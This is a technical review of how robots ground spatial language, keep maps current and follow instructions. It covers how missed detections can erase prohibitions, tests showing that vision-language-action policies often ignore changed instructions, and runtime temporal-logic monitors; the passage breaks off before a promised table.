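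LIMP's notation cannot record the speaker's viewpoint, which can determine which side "left" refers to. In one worked example in LIMP's prompt, the speaker wants a bag near "the kettle on the left of the green seat" and adds "I am standing by the sink". The example's answer uses the sink only as the place to deliver the bag, though the speaker may also have mentioned it to explain which side of the seat is the left.

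LIMP's published scores wouldn't reveal this kind of error. Its word error rates were very good, at 0.07 for identifying the objects in an instruction and 0.03 for the relations between them. These rates compare the wording of the descriptors with a reference answer, and the wording is the same in every row of the table above. Quartey and colleagues don't report separately how often LIMP found the right object in the room.

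### How a prohibition disappears

A detector will sometimes miss an object. The consequence depends on whether the robot was supposed to go to that object or stay away from it.

If OWL-ViT misses both whiteboards, LIMP has no position to place goal points around, so the motion planner finds no route. The robot stays where it is, and the user can see that something is wrong.

Suppose OWL-ViT finds the toy and the whiteboards but misses the other robot. LIMP's map-marking procedure marks the points around each object's recorded positions, so with no position recorded for the other robot, it marks no forbidden points. "Near the other robot" is then false everywhere on the map, and the planner returns a route that satisfies even the strictest version of the formula but may pass within a few centimetres of the other robot. Quartey and colleagues don't discuss this failure, but it follows from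 their pseudocode.

The same thing can happen when the detector works perfectly. The instruction describes the other robot as "in front of the toy", so that robot also has to pass the spatial filter. If it is at (3.3, 2.8), 0.7 metres in front of the toy with the original axes, it passes with a threshold of 0.5 metres and LIMP avoids it. Raising the threshold to one metre leaves B as the only matching whiteboard, but the other robot then fails the test, so LIMP drops it from the map and the prohibition has no effect.

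Other mistakes also have different consequences for goals and for things to avoid.

| Mistake | If the object is a goal | If the robot should avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| LIMP misses it | No route | No forbidden area |
| LIMP sees one that isn't there | A trip to the wrong place | A needless detour, or no route |
| Several objects match | The robot may go to any of them | The robot avoids them all |

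The dangerous error is a false match when the robot is looking for a goal, but a miss when it is looking for something to avoid. Using one confidence threshold for both is therefore a poor compromise, and it would be safer to set a lower threshold for objects the robot should avoid. The planner could also ignore the spatial description and avoid every robot it finds, though this would make some routes longer. LIMP photographs the scene again before grasping an object, but its procedure includes no second look for objects to avoid.

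The simplest protection would be to check that every object in the formula has at least one position on the map, and to ask the user about any that doesn't. LIMP already extracts the list of objects for its dialogue. An object with no position may be absent, or the robot may have failed to detect it. Quartey notes that planners conventionally treat any fact missing from their description of the world as false, whereas failing to detect a book is no evidence that there is no book. The user may know which explanation is right. Someone who says "watch out for the dog" may know that the dog is asleep upstairs, or may be looking straight at it.

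This check wouldn't catch every loss. If two robots are in front of the toy and LIMP finds only one, the list still looks complete. The user can also inspect the objects LIMP found in a three-dimensional view, but has to notice that something is missing, and LIMP has no interactive way to correct the detector.

### Better detectors, and relations that are still hard

Detection has improved since OWL-ViT appeared in 2022. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model from Meta that finds, outlines and tracks every object matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". The model's developers report an average precision of 48.8 out of 100 on LVIS, a test with a large vocabulary of objects, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. Average precision rises when a model finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. It isn't the percentage of objects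 found, so it doesn't measure how often a robot would overlook something it should avoid.

SAM 3 could replace both of LIMP's vision models. It accepts simple noun phrases and isn't designed for long descriptions. That is fine for LIMP, because its descriptors already separate the object ("whiteboard") from its location ("in front of the toy"). Carion and colleagues also trained SAM 3 on many difficult negatives, which are phrases for things an annotator might expect in the picture but that aren't there.

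The most relevant part for prohibitions is the presence score, an estimate of whether the thing described is anywhere in the image. SAM 3 multiplies this by a separate score for each candidate:

final score = p(present) × p(candidate matches | present)

Suppose the other robot is half hidden behind a desk, with a presence score of 0.4 and a match score of 0.9. The product is 0.36, so a system with a cut-off of 0.5 would discard the detection. But a presence score of 0.4, unlike one of 0.01, could give a robot reason to drive round the desk and take another picture before it decides that the way is clear. The presence score covers only one image, so even a reliable "absent" doesn't rule out a robot in a corner that the camera hasn't captured.

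Progress on spatial relations has been less even. *LRR-Bench* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on synthetic images, and they matched people only on the two simplest tasks. Even the best models scored close to zero on several others, while people were nearly perfect on every task. *Lost in Space?* (January 2026) reported that GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models were close to perfect on WhatsUp, a test of simple relations within one picture that models did badly on in 2023. It also found that current models struggle to tell how the camera moved between two pictures (relative camera pose).

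A robot needs to relate different viewpoints because the person giving the instruction rarely sees what the robot's camera sees. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, point out that people often leave out the frame of reference and existing models then give inconsistent answers. To fix this, they fine-tune the models on scene descriptions that label the frame and each object's orientation.

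Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026) ran the most direct test in *Contextual Observer Grounding*. They gave models up to 30 pictures of a simulated house, taken from a robot's height, and a sentence from somebody who had been in it. In one example, the person noticed a book to the left of the bed while replacing a light bulb. The model had to work out where the person was standing, choose a picture, and mark where the book should be in it. The book was usually not in the pictures.

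The test had 813 cases, each in three versions. In the first, the sentence mentioned only the activity. In the second, it also named the object the person was using, in this example a floor lamp. In the third, the model got a picture from the person's viewpoint instead of the tour of the house. For four of the ten models, the table shows the average distance between the model's mark and the correct point, as a fraction of the image's width.

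| Model | Activity only | Object named | Person's view shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.372 | 0.364 | 0.232 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 0.294 | 0.282 | 0.237 |
| Gemini-Robotics-ER | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.507 |

Naming the floor lamp hardly helped any of the models. Showing them the person's view usually helped, but the remaining errors were large. Given the camera's field of view, GPT-5.4's average error of 0.189 corresponds to about 1.35 metres for an object three metres away. For comparison, always pointing at the centre of the image would give an error of about 0.38 if the correct points were spread evenly over it.

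These numbers probably make the models look worse than they are. "To the left of the bed" covers a lot of floor, but the test counts only one computed point as correct, so even a sensible answer has some error. Guessing the position of an object that isn't in the picture is also harder than choosing between two visible whiteboards. Models newer than GPT-5.4 already exist. Shirasaka and colleagues found that the models did better when prompted to work through the viewpoint and the relation explicitly.

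LIMP's geometric rules avoid some of these difficulties. Once the positions and axes are right, comparing two numbers is more reliable than asking a model what is in front of what. But the rules need a viewpoint, and the models are still poor at inferring one from a sentence. A robot that can see the user could use their position as the viewpoint, or it could show them a photograph with both whiteboards outlined and ask which one they meant.

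### Planning with uncertain positions

LIMP's planner treats every position on the map as exact. It could allow for errors by adjusting its distances. Suppose "near" means within one metre, and measurements show that 95% of position errors are below 0.3 metres. The planner can then keep the robot at least 1.3 metres from the recorded position of anything it should avoid, and bring it within 0.7 metres of the recorded position of a goal. As long as the errors are below 0.3 metres, the robot will be more than one metre from what it should avoid and less than one metre from the goal.

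Conformal prediction can supply the 0.3. An engineer measures the position error for 99 objects and takes the 95th smallest. The next object's error will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the object is exchangeable with the other 99. Roughly, this means it comes from the same conditions and the order of the objects doesn't matter. Measurements from a tidy office wouldn't support the guarantee in a greenhouse.

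*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the related problem of deciding from a camera image whether a proposition is true. An engineer supplies reference images, for example of an empty gripper, and a pretrained network turns these and the current camera image into vectors. The proposition counts as true while the current image's vector is within a calibrated distance ε of the nearest reference vector, so the method doesn't have to detect objects or estimate positions.

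In one of their examples, the limit ε is 0.409 and the distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the last distance, from the frame in which the gripper has grasped the object, is over the limit. The earlier steps pass by 0.082, 0.035 and 0.006, and these shrinking margins show the proposition getting closer to failing, which a plain true or false would not show.

Kapoor and colleagues built this to monitor a run. To use such propositions in planning, a robot would have to predict what its camera would see along routes it hasn't taken yet. Wider margins are easier to add to a planner like LIMP's, but they don't help the robot avoid an object the detector missed, because there is no recorded position to keep away from.

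Errors in one part of the system can also spread to others. If LIMP misplaces the toy, it may choose the wrong whiteboard and decide that the other robot isn't in front of the toy. Quartey therefore warns against multiplying the confidence scores of separate components as if they were independent. Components that agree may all be relying on the same mistake.

### When the robot changes the room

LIMP assumes that the room stays the same between mapping and execution. That assumption could fail in the plush toy example, because the object to avoid is itself a robot. If that robot drives away after mapping, LIMP will keep its own robot clear of an empty patch of floor and treat the other robot's new position as free. Ordinary collision avoidance might prevent a crash, but it wouldn't keep the distance the user asked for.

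LIMP's map also goes out of date when the robot completes a delivery, because it still shows the toy in its old place. Continuously updating the positions doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose LIMP has chosen whiteboard B because it is in front of the toy, and the robot carries the toy towards it. If the system updates the toy's position and evaluates the descriptor again, B will stop being "in front of the toy" before the robot arrives, because of the robot's own movement. The robot needs to use the description once to choose a whiteboard, then remember which one it chose. Quartey distinguishes an object's description, which can change when the robot moves the object, from its fixed identity.

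REALM, the system Quartey developed with George Konidaris to follow LIMP, keeps track of identities across instructions. It stores the scene as millions of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs called Gaussians. Software can render them as a realistic picture from any viewpoint, and each blob has its own position, so REALM can move an object by moving the blobs that belong to it. When somebody gives an instruction, REALM renders pictures of the current scene, finds the objects in them and uses LIMP's method to plan. It then updates the scene in three stages:

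- **Predict.** REALM takes the object's final position from the plan and moves its blobs there. For a blob with position m relative to the object, the new position is R′m + t′, where R′ and t′ are the object's planned orientation and position. Nothing else in the scene changes.
- **Reconcile.** Moving the object exposes whatever was behind or beneath it. REALM collects pictures of the changed areas, which can come from a real camera or from an image-generation model, to fill in the gaps.
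- **Commit.** REALM adjusts the blobs in the affected areas to match those pictures, restores the moved object to its predicted position and shape, and runs a series of checks. If the new scene passes, the next instruction starts from it. REALM also keeps the earlier scenes so that it can reverse the change.

The prediction depends on knowing which blobs belong to the object. In Quartey's test scene, a garden with about 6.1 million blobs, an early selection rule assigned 724 to a blue ball. Of these, 470 had centres outside the box around the ball, so moving the ball would also have moved bits of the table and the ground. A stricter rule selected only 254 blobs. The share of the selected image area that showed the ball rose from 39% to 74%, and the selection still covered the whole ball.

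The first instruction in the garden study was to fetch the ball from under a table and leave it beside a potted conifer. The second was to stop by a garden ornament, collect the ball from beside the conifer and put it on the table. After the first plan, REALM moved the 254 blobs and left the other 6,124,832 unchanged. For the second instruction, it found the ball in newly rendered pictures, 1.9 centimetres from the predicted position and 3.7 metres from where the ball had started. REALM identified it as the same ball and planned from there.

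The study simulated moving the ball in a reconstruction of a real garden, and an image-generation model made the pictures of the aftermath. REALM itself predicted the depth values for those pictures. The 1.9-centimetre result therefore shows that REALM can find an object where it has just put it on its own map. This is a useful test of whether REALM keeps track of its own changes, and LIMP's fixed map would have failed it, but it doesn't show whether a real ball would be there. The generated pictures improved the appearance of the scene. In views that REALM hadn't used for fitting, the error in the changed areas fell by 12.2% after the first instruction and 2.7% after the second, measured against other generated pictures.

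Quartey acknowledges that a physical robot would need new observations to correct the map after a failed grasp or a slip. The commit stage would have to change too. As described, it restores the ball to its planned position after fitting the pictures, so real photographs of an empty table could change the ball's colour but not its location. If the new scene failed the checks, REALM would keep the previous scene, which could be the prediction with the ball already on the table.

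### Updating the map from what the camera sees

DynaMem, a 2025 system, relies on observation instead. According to Quartey, it keeps a memory of three-dimensional points and updates it while the robot works, as objects move, appear and disappear. The table compares this approach with the version of REALM's update tested in the garden study. The outcomes it lists follow from how the two methods work and aren't experimental results.

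| Event | Update from the plan | Update from observation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot puts the ball on the table as planned | Correct at once | Correct once the camera sees the ball |
| The ball slips out of the gripper on the way | Wrong | Correct once the camera sees where it fell |
| A person moves the ball while the robot is elsewhere | Wrong | Out of date until the robot looks again |
| The robot puts the ball inside a closed box | Correct | The ball's position is unknown |
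| There are two identical balls and the robot moves one | Knows which one moved | May confuse them |

The two approaches fail in different situations, so a robot should probably use both. Quartey suggests using the predicted effect of an action to decide what the robot observes next. After putting the ball down, the robot would photograph the place where the ball should be, which takes much less work than mapping the garden again. If the ball is there, the map keeps its new position and identity. If it isn't, the robot has to search for it before accepting another instruction about it.

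The system must also use observations to remove objects from the map, which brings back the problem with prohibitions. If it deletes an object whenever the detector fails to find it, a single missed detection can erase the other robot from a correct map. It is safer to delete an object only after the camera has had a clear view of its recorded location and the depth readings show empty space there. Even then, the other robot has probably moved elsewhere. If the user asked the robot to keep away from it, the system should treat its position as unknown and look for it before planning a route.

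## Do policies that act directly from words and images follow the instruction?

When LIMP makes a mistake, someone can look for it in the formula, the object positions or the route. A VLA turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there is nothing comparable to inspect. Testing whether the robot completes the requested task isn't enough to show that it followed the instruction, because it can complete the task without using the instruction.

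Suppose a VLA learns from demonstrations in which one arrangement of groceries always comes with the request to put the ketchup in the basket. The policy can learn to pick up the ketchup whenever it sees that arrangement, regardless of the instruction. It will then pass any test that pairs that arrangement with that request, and the mistake will show only when somebody requests a different item, such as the milk.

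Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. A policy that uses only the image learns p(a | v), while one that also uses the instruction learns p(a | v, ℓ). Bayes' rule connects them:

p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

If every demonstration in a scene has the same instruction ℓ, then p(ℓ | a, v) and p(ℓ | v) both equal 1 for action a and image v, so a policy that uses the image and the instruction is identical to one that uses the image alone. If half the demonstrations ask for ketchup and half for milk, reaching for the ketchup has a probability of 0.5 given the image alone and 1 given the image and the word "ketchup", so training rewards a policy for using the instruction.

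Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the limit on this reward as

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the image is known. The right side, H(ℓ | v), is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. With two equally likely tasks, the limit is 1 bit. If one of them accounts for 95% of the demonstrations, the limit falls to about 0.29 bits, and with a single task it is zero. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy using only images comes within H(ℓ | v) of the best possible training loss, so training hardly penalises that policy when H(ℓ | v) is small.

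Lian and colleagues conclude that ordinary imitation can't teach a policy to depend on the instruction when the scene determines the task. They are right that such data doesn't reward using the instruction, but a VLA starts from a vision-language model that already connects words with objects, and it might keep that ability. Two policies with the same training loss can also respond differently to a changed instruction, so the question needs experiments.

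### Training without the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with 4 billion parameters in its vision-language part and hid the instruction from it. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

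| LIBERO suite | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

Each scene in the first three suites comes with one task, while in Goal the same arrangement of objects can come with several, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. Goal has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking one at random.

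Three of the suites can't measure instruction-following, because a policy can score highly on them without instructions. A policy trained with instructions may still use them, and the 97.4% on Goal shows that the model can do so when the task requires it. But it may use the instructions only as labels for ten memorised movements.

A third experiment by Lian and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained on two large collections of real demonstrations and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different. The policy without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time, while a comparable model with instructions reached 55.2%. Lian and colleagues call the near-zero result the key evidence for a visual shortcut, but the gap between the two models suggests that the instruction may have contributed a great deal in this test.

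### Same scene, different instruction

A more direct test keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran this test on LIBERO-Object, where each scene contains six objects that the robot can pick up. For example, they changed "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket".

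They tested two VLAs, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA, and two world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as actions. All four had already been trained on LIBERO. They also tested the two VLAs on real robots in six scenes. In the table, the "usual" object is the one named in the original instruction.

| Setting and model | Went for requested object | Went for usual object | Completed requested task | Completed usual task |
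|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The robots could pick things up, but they usually picked up the wrong object. A policy that chose at random among the six objects would have selected the requested one about 17% of the time, more often than any of these models did.

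The models did react to the wording. Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with random sentences from templates that could produce, for example, "Find the rusty umbrella and bring it to the volcano." The new sentences didn't request the original task, so a lower completion rate on that task is better. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 still completed it 64.9% of the time, down from 98.2%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't determine the task, the rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%.

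A policy can also respond to a changed instruction in the wrong way. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes a scene shortcut, in which the policy performs the task it associates with the scene, from an instruction shortcut, in which the words select a place remembered from training. Two tests separate them:

| Test | Follows the instruction | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
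| Ask for another object in the same scene | Goes to that object | Goes to the scene's usual target | Goes where that object was in training |
| Swap two objects and keep the instruction | Goes to the requested object's new place | Goes to its old place | Goes to its old place |

In the swap test, five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object used to be, although another object now stood there. When the instruction changed instead, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene rather than the new instruction. Other models moved to a different place, but it was one they had memorized. They would have passed a test that only checked whether changing the words changed the movement.

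The same problem affects verbs. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that π0.5 reverted to a task from its training when the instruction used a new verb. The policy responded to both the words and the scene, but it didn't combine them to choose the right action.

### Same instruction, different picture

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, reversed the experiment by fixing the instruction and changing the image. They trained a VLA built on a 1-billion-parameter model to make short movements with a stated direction, such as "move upward to approach the target". They measured whether each predicted movement ended on the commanded side of its starting point, and how closely its direction matched the demonstration. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite. Each row covers 100 cases.

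| Image given with the instruction | Commanded side | Similarity to demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The matching image | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| An image from the opposite movement | 35% | 0.03 |

A robot moving in random directions would end on the commanded side half the time. The 35% in the last row therefore means that the image often overrode the word. Given the word "up" and an image from a downward movement, the robot tended to go down.

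A robot needs the image to find the target, so relying on it isn't a fault in itself. The altered inputs were also unnatural. The policy had always had an image in training, and in the last row the image came from a different run while the reported arm position stayed the same, so the two could contradict each other. The experiment shows that one small model hadn't learned what "up" means independently of the picture. It is weaker evidence of how often a robot with a working camera would go the wrong way.

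### Looking inside the network

A robot asked for milk might pick up ketchup because its network lost the word "milk" during processing. Jiang and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly from the part of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that represents the instruction, both before and after fine-tuning.

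The probes show that the network retains the word "milk", but they are a weak test of understanding. The word is in the instruction, so we would expect a classifier to recover it from the network's representation of the instruction. The probes don't show whether the information reaches the part that generates actions, or whether the network has connected the word to the carton in the image.

Other measurements point to a failure of that connection. In one example, when Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce. They also found that π0.5's representations of instructions clustered by the object named before fine-tuning, but that after fine-tuning, those in the middle layers clustered by the scene in which the instructions were given.

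They also used the size of the signals that attention passes along to estimate how much the instruction contributes to the action. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26–28% on LIBERO and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. But this measure predicts behaviour poorly. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin, even though the measured share was about fifteen times smaller on RoboTwin.

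Jiang and colleagues say that none of this establishes a cause. Changing the network's internal values and observing the robot would give stronger evidence. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that such interventions changed which action the policy chose in two VLA architectures. When verifying a robot, reading the requested object from the network's internal values is no substitute for checking which object the robot picks up. A monitor that read "milk" from those values would have approved most of the wrong grasps.

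### Instructions about how to do the task

The tests so far concern which task the robot performs, whereas an instruction like "Watch out for the robot in front of the toy" concerns how it performs the task. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, call these "What-level" and "How-level" instructions. How-level instructions can specify the path to take or the part of an object to grasp.

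Park and colleagues collected 684 failed attempts by five VLAs at simple simulated tasks. For each failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro watched the video and wrote a short correction, such as a direction in which to move the gripper. The team checked 50 of these by hand and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong. They then reran each attempt from the same starting point in three ways:

- A plain retry kept the instruction and changed only the random seed, which affects the movements the policy generates.
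- A correction kept the original seed and added the advice.
- An inverted correction kept the original seed and added the opposite advice.

The reported percentages correspond to 143 rescued attempts with a plain retry, 70 with a correction and 56 with an inverted correction. The comparison with retries is somewhat unfair to corrections, because a retry doesn't reuse the random seed that had just led to failure. The comparison between corrections and inverted corrections doesn't have this problem, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

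Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was at fault. A typical demonstration has one instruction for the whole episode, so the words stay the same while the robot approaches, grasps and carries. They added a description of the current movement to each segment of 43,771 demonstrations and retrained the models. They then compared the paths under a correction and under its opposite. With the retrained models, the path under the correction lay further in the stated direction in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for models trained on the original instructions and 50% expected by chance.

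This is good evidence that the lack of varied instructions causes part of the problem. But the retrained models didn't consistently complete more tasks, and they didn't follow unfamiliar kinds of advice. In a new benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, the instruction specified which end of a carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. The retrained models complied in 35% and 44% of their successful attempts, compared with about 50% expected if they had ignored the instruction.

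A third SIMPLER-IN task comes closest to a prohibition. An invisible barrier blocks one side of the carrot, and the instruction tells the robot to approach from the open side. In every successful attempt by every model, the gripper passed over the barrier. A policy that always approached from the same side should have complied about half the time by chance, so the usual approach probably crosses the barrier whichever side is open. The task therefore tests whether a policy can abandon its normal movement, and none of the models could do so.

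When a second model watched the robot and kept adding advice, the average success rate of the three general-purpose VLAs fell from 69.4% to 56.5%. The retrained models' rate fell only from 52.8% to 50.8%. A spoken correction may therefore not stop a robot that is heading for the object next to its target. All of Park and colleagues' experiments used one type of robot arm, one simulator and short tasks, and some of the advice was probably wrong.

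### Can better training solve the problem?

LangForce, which Lian and colleagues propose, trains two versions of the policy together, one that predicts the action from the image alone and one that also uses the instruction. An extra term in the training objective favours actions that carry information about the instruction beyond what the image reveals. The method raised the success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. LangForce was also one of the five models that Park and colleagues tested, and it didn't clearly benefit from advice about how to do a task.

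APT, the method by Xu and colleagues, first trains the action-generating part of the network on images and movements alone, then adds the instructions in a second stage. The first stage deliberately teaches the shortcut of predicting movements without the instruction. They argue that once the network has learned everything the image can predict, it can reduce its errors further only by using the instruction. By their own bound, though, this further reduction is almost zero if each scene has only one task, so the argument requires data in which some scenes have several tasks.

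Xu and colleagues tested APT on a simulated pick-and-place benchmark. Each training scene contains four objects drawn at random from 25, and the target is also random. They scored whether the robot followed the instruction separately from whether it completed the task.

| Test conditions | π0.5, followed instruction | APT, followed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 98% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 82% | 88% |
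| Unfamiliar containers | 94% | 96% |
| Unfamiliar objects and surroundings | 62% | 82% |

In the last row, APT improved instruction-following by 20 percentage points. Task success rose by much less, from 50% to 58% or 62%, depending on the version of APT. A benchmark that measured only task success would have missed much of the improvement in instruction-following.

The 98% for π0.5 matters at least as much as APT's gains, because Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 went for the requested object in only 13% of their simulated trials. The scoring and simulators differ, but the most likely explanation is the fine-tuning data. LIBERO-Object pairs each scene with one target, whereas Xu and colleagues' scenes don't determine the target. π0.5 also did well on real robots after fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations with varied instructions and layouts, completing 27 of 30 tasks with familiar objects,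 compared with 29 for APT. VLAs therefore don't inherently ignore instructions, and engineers can do a lot to prevent the problem by collecting data for several tasks in each scene.

Better training methods help less when the data lacks that variety. Xu and colleagues compared policies on LIBERO-PRO, which swaps objects or changes the requested one. APT had the best average, at 27%. LangForce averaged 14%, π0.5 averaged 11%, and OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

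Longer instructions are also still difficult. Xu and colleagues asked real robots to put a tea bag in a box, close the box, and then put a pepper on a plate. When they split the task into two separate instructions, π0.5 and APT performed about equally well. When they combined them in one prompt, π0.5 failed all 20 trials, 12 times by confusing the tasks and 8 times by choosing a wrong object. APT succeeded in 13. This supports the systems in which a planner keeps track of the order and gives the VLA one step at a time.

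It is less certain how far these findings apply to the best current robots. The diagnostic experiments mostly used small models that anyone can download. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 come from leading companies, so the problem isn't confined to academic prototypes, but Jiang and colleagues tested public versions adapted to particular benchmarks. Their results don't establish how newer laboratory models such as π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 1.5 would behave. Researchers could run the same test on these newer models, since it doesn't require access to a model's parameters.

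### Designing a fair test

A test of instruction-following needs scenes that allow several tasks, and instructions for more than one of them. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes RoboTwin-IF, a benchmark that uses pairs of goals differing in one respect, such as the order of two targets, and starts both from the same image. It generates both the instruction and the success check from a structured record of each goal, which reduces the risk of a mismatch between them.

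The movements should also be easy, so that clumsiness isn't mistaken for misunderstanding. *RoboFollow* (2026) therefore uses simple objects and short movements that the policies were trained on. Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the robot first tried to grasp, which gives a result even when the grasp fails.

*MESA* (2026) summarises a policy's choices in one number, the language-following rate:

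L = S / (S + D)

S is the share of attempts that complete the requested task, and D is the share that complete a different one. Jiang and colleagues' simulation results for π0.5 give an L of 11.5 / (11.5 + 69.5), or about 14%. The formula leaves out attempts that complete nothing, so a robot that completes the requested task once in 100 attempts and completes nothing in the other 99 would score 100%. L is therefore informative only alongside S.

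Automatic scoring can also go wrong. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) describes tests in which the robot sometimes achieved the requested spatial relation by moving the wrong object. If the instruction is to put the cup to the left of the plate, for example, pushing the plate to the right of the cup produces the same arrangement. The relation can also disappear if the robot keeps moving. A scorer therefore has to check which object moved and whether the result lasted.

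The same design could test a prohibition. Suppose two routes to the whiteboard are equally long, one past another robot and one past a chair. An evaluator would run the task from the same starting position with "keep away from the robot" and with "keep away from the chair", and record the route each time. A policy that follows the prohibition should switch routes when the words change. One that always takes the same route will comply with one instruction by luck, so the evaluator should count a pair as correct only if the policy obeys both.

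## Can a learned policy be held to a formal requirement while it acts?

Testing a VLA with paired instructions can show that it tends to ignore "keep away from the robot", but it can't stop the robot from driving too close. Preventing that requires a program that checks the robot's behavior against a formula as it moves, and a way for the result to affect what it does next. The formula can be an input to the policy, a criterion for choosing among the actions the policy proposes, a term in the controller's objective, or a filter that blocks actions.

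### What a monitor can report during a run

Suppose a monitor checks the formula (¬r) U (d ∧ ¬r), which requires our robot to stay away from the other robot (r means "near the other robot") until it has delivered the toy (d). At any point in the run, the robot has violated the formula, satisfied it, or done neither yet.

Some monitors cannot report that a run is still inconclusive. At each step, the camera-based monitor by Kapoor and colleagues treats the run so far as if it were complete and returns +1 or −1. The table compares this rule with a monitor that has three verdicts.

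| Run so far | Three verdicts | Two verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| On the way, never near the other robot | Inconclusive | −1 |
| On the way, has been near the other robot | Violated | −1 |
| Toy delivered, never near the other robot | Satisfied | +1 |
| Toy delivered, was near the other robot on the way | Violated | −1 |

A robot that has obeyed the prohibition but not yet delivered gets −1, and so does one that has already broken the prohibition. A program that stopped the robot at −1 would therefore stop even a well-behaved robot at the first step. Engineers can avoid this by monitoring the prohibition and the goal separately. For the prohibition, G ¬r, −1 is final and +1 means "not broken so far". For the goal, F d, +1 is final and −1 means "not delivered yet".

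Many systems that use signal temporal logic (STL) compute a number called robustness, which measures how far a run is from breaking or meeting the requirement. For "at least a metre from the other robot", robustness is the measured distance minus one metre. "And" and "always" take the smallest value among their parts or steps, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. If the distances over three steps are 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1 metres, the robustness of "always at least a metre away" is 0.1. A controller can use this number to guide the robot, which it can't do with only a pass or fail result.

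### Where the monitor gets its facts

A monitor's result is only as reliable as its truth values for r and d. Kapoor and colleagues compute these values by applying a threshold to the distance between the vectors for the camera image and the reference images.

They tested this on recordings of real robot arms from DROID, a large collection of demonstrations. The average F1 score, which balances missed detections against false ones, was 0.81 out of 1. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, asked to judge the same frames, scored 0.39, though a result from such a small model is little evidence of what larger ones could do. The monitor got the order of the phases right in four of five episodes. In the fifth, images from different phases had vectors that were too close together. The monitor did worse on a simulated block-sorting task, with an F1 score of 0.59.

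The choice of threshold matters as much as the average score. Kapoor and colleagues offer a version of the monitor that uses conformal prediction to make missed detections rare. In a simulated driving task, this version detected 93% of real arrivals at a goal, up from 83%, but 79% of the arrivals it reported were real, down from 87%.

They describe this threshold as oriented towards safety, but, as with object detection, that is true only for things the robot should avoid. The prohibition in (¬r) U (d ∧ ¬r) ends at delivery, so a monitor that reports delivery too early also stops checking for the other robot too early. The engineer should therefore choose a threshold for d that rarely gives a false report.

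Most of the results below come from simulators, where a program can read object positions directly. These results show how well each method works when its information about the scene is accurate.

### Giving the policy the formula

The most direct approach is to give the policy the formula as an input. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadcopter in a warehouse. Its policy, built on π0.5, receives camera images, an instruction to visit certain regions in order, and an STL formula that adds a requirement, such as staying below a given height for a given time.

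A small network reads the formula as a graph of operators and thresholds and turns it into vectors, which the policy processes along with the image and the instruction. Wang and colleagues first trained this network to predict the robustness of recorded flights, so that its vectors would reflect what a formula requires. They then adapted the policy in two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The policy learned to copy flights that satisfied the formula it was given.
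2. **Preference.** The policy learned from 13,494 pairs of flights with the same task, the same formula and similar starting points. One flight in each pair satisfied the formula and the other clearly violated it, and training pushed the policy towards the first.

The table compares the result with the original policy, which never saw the formula.

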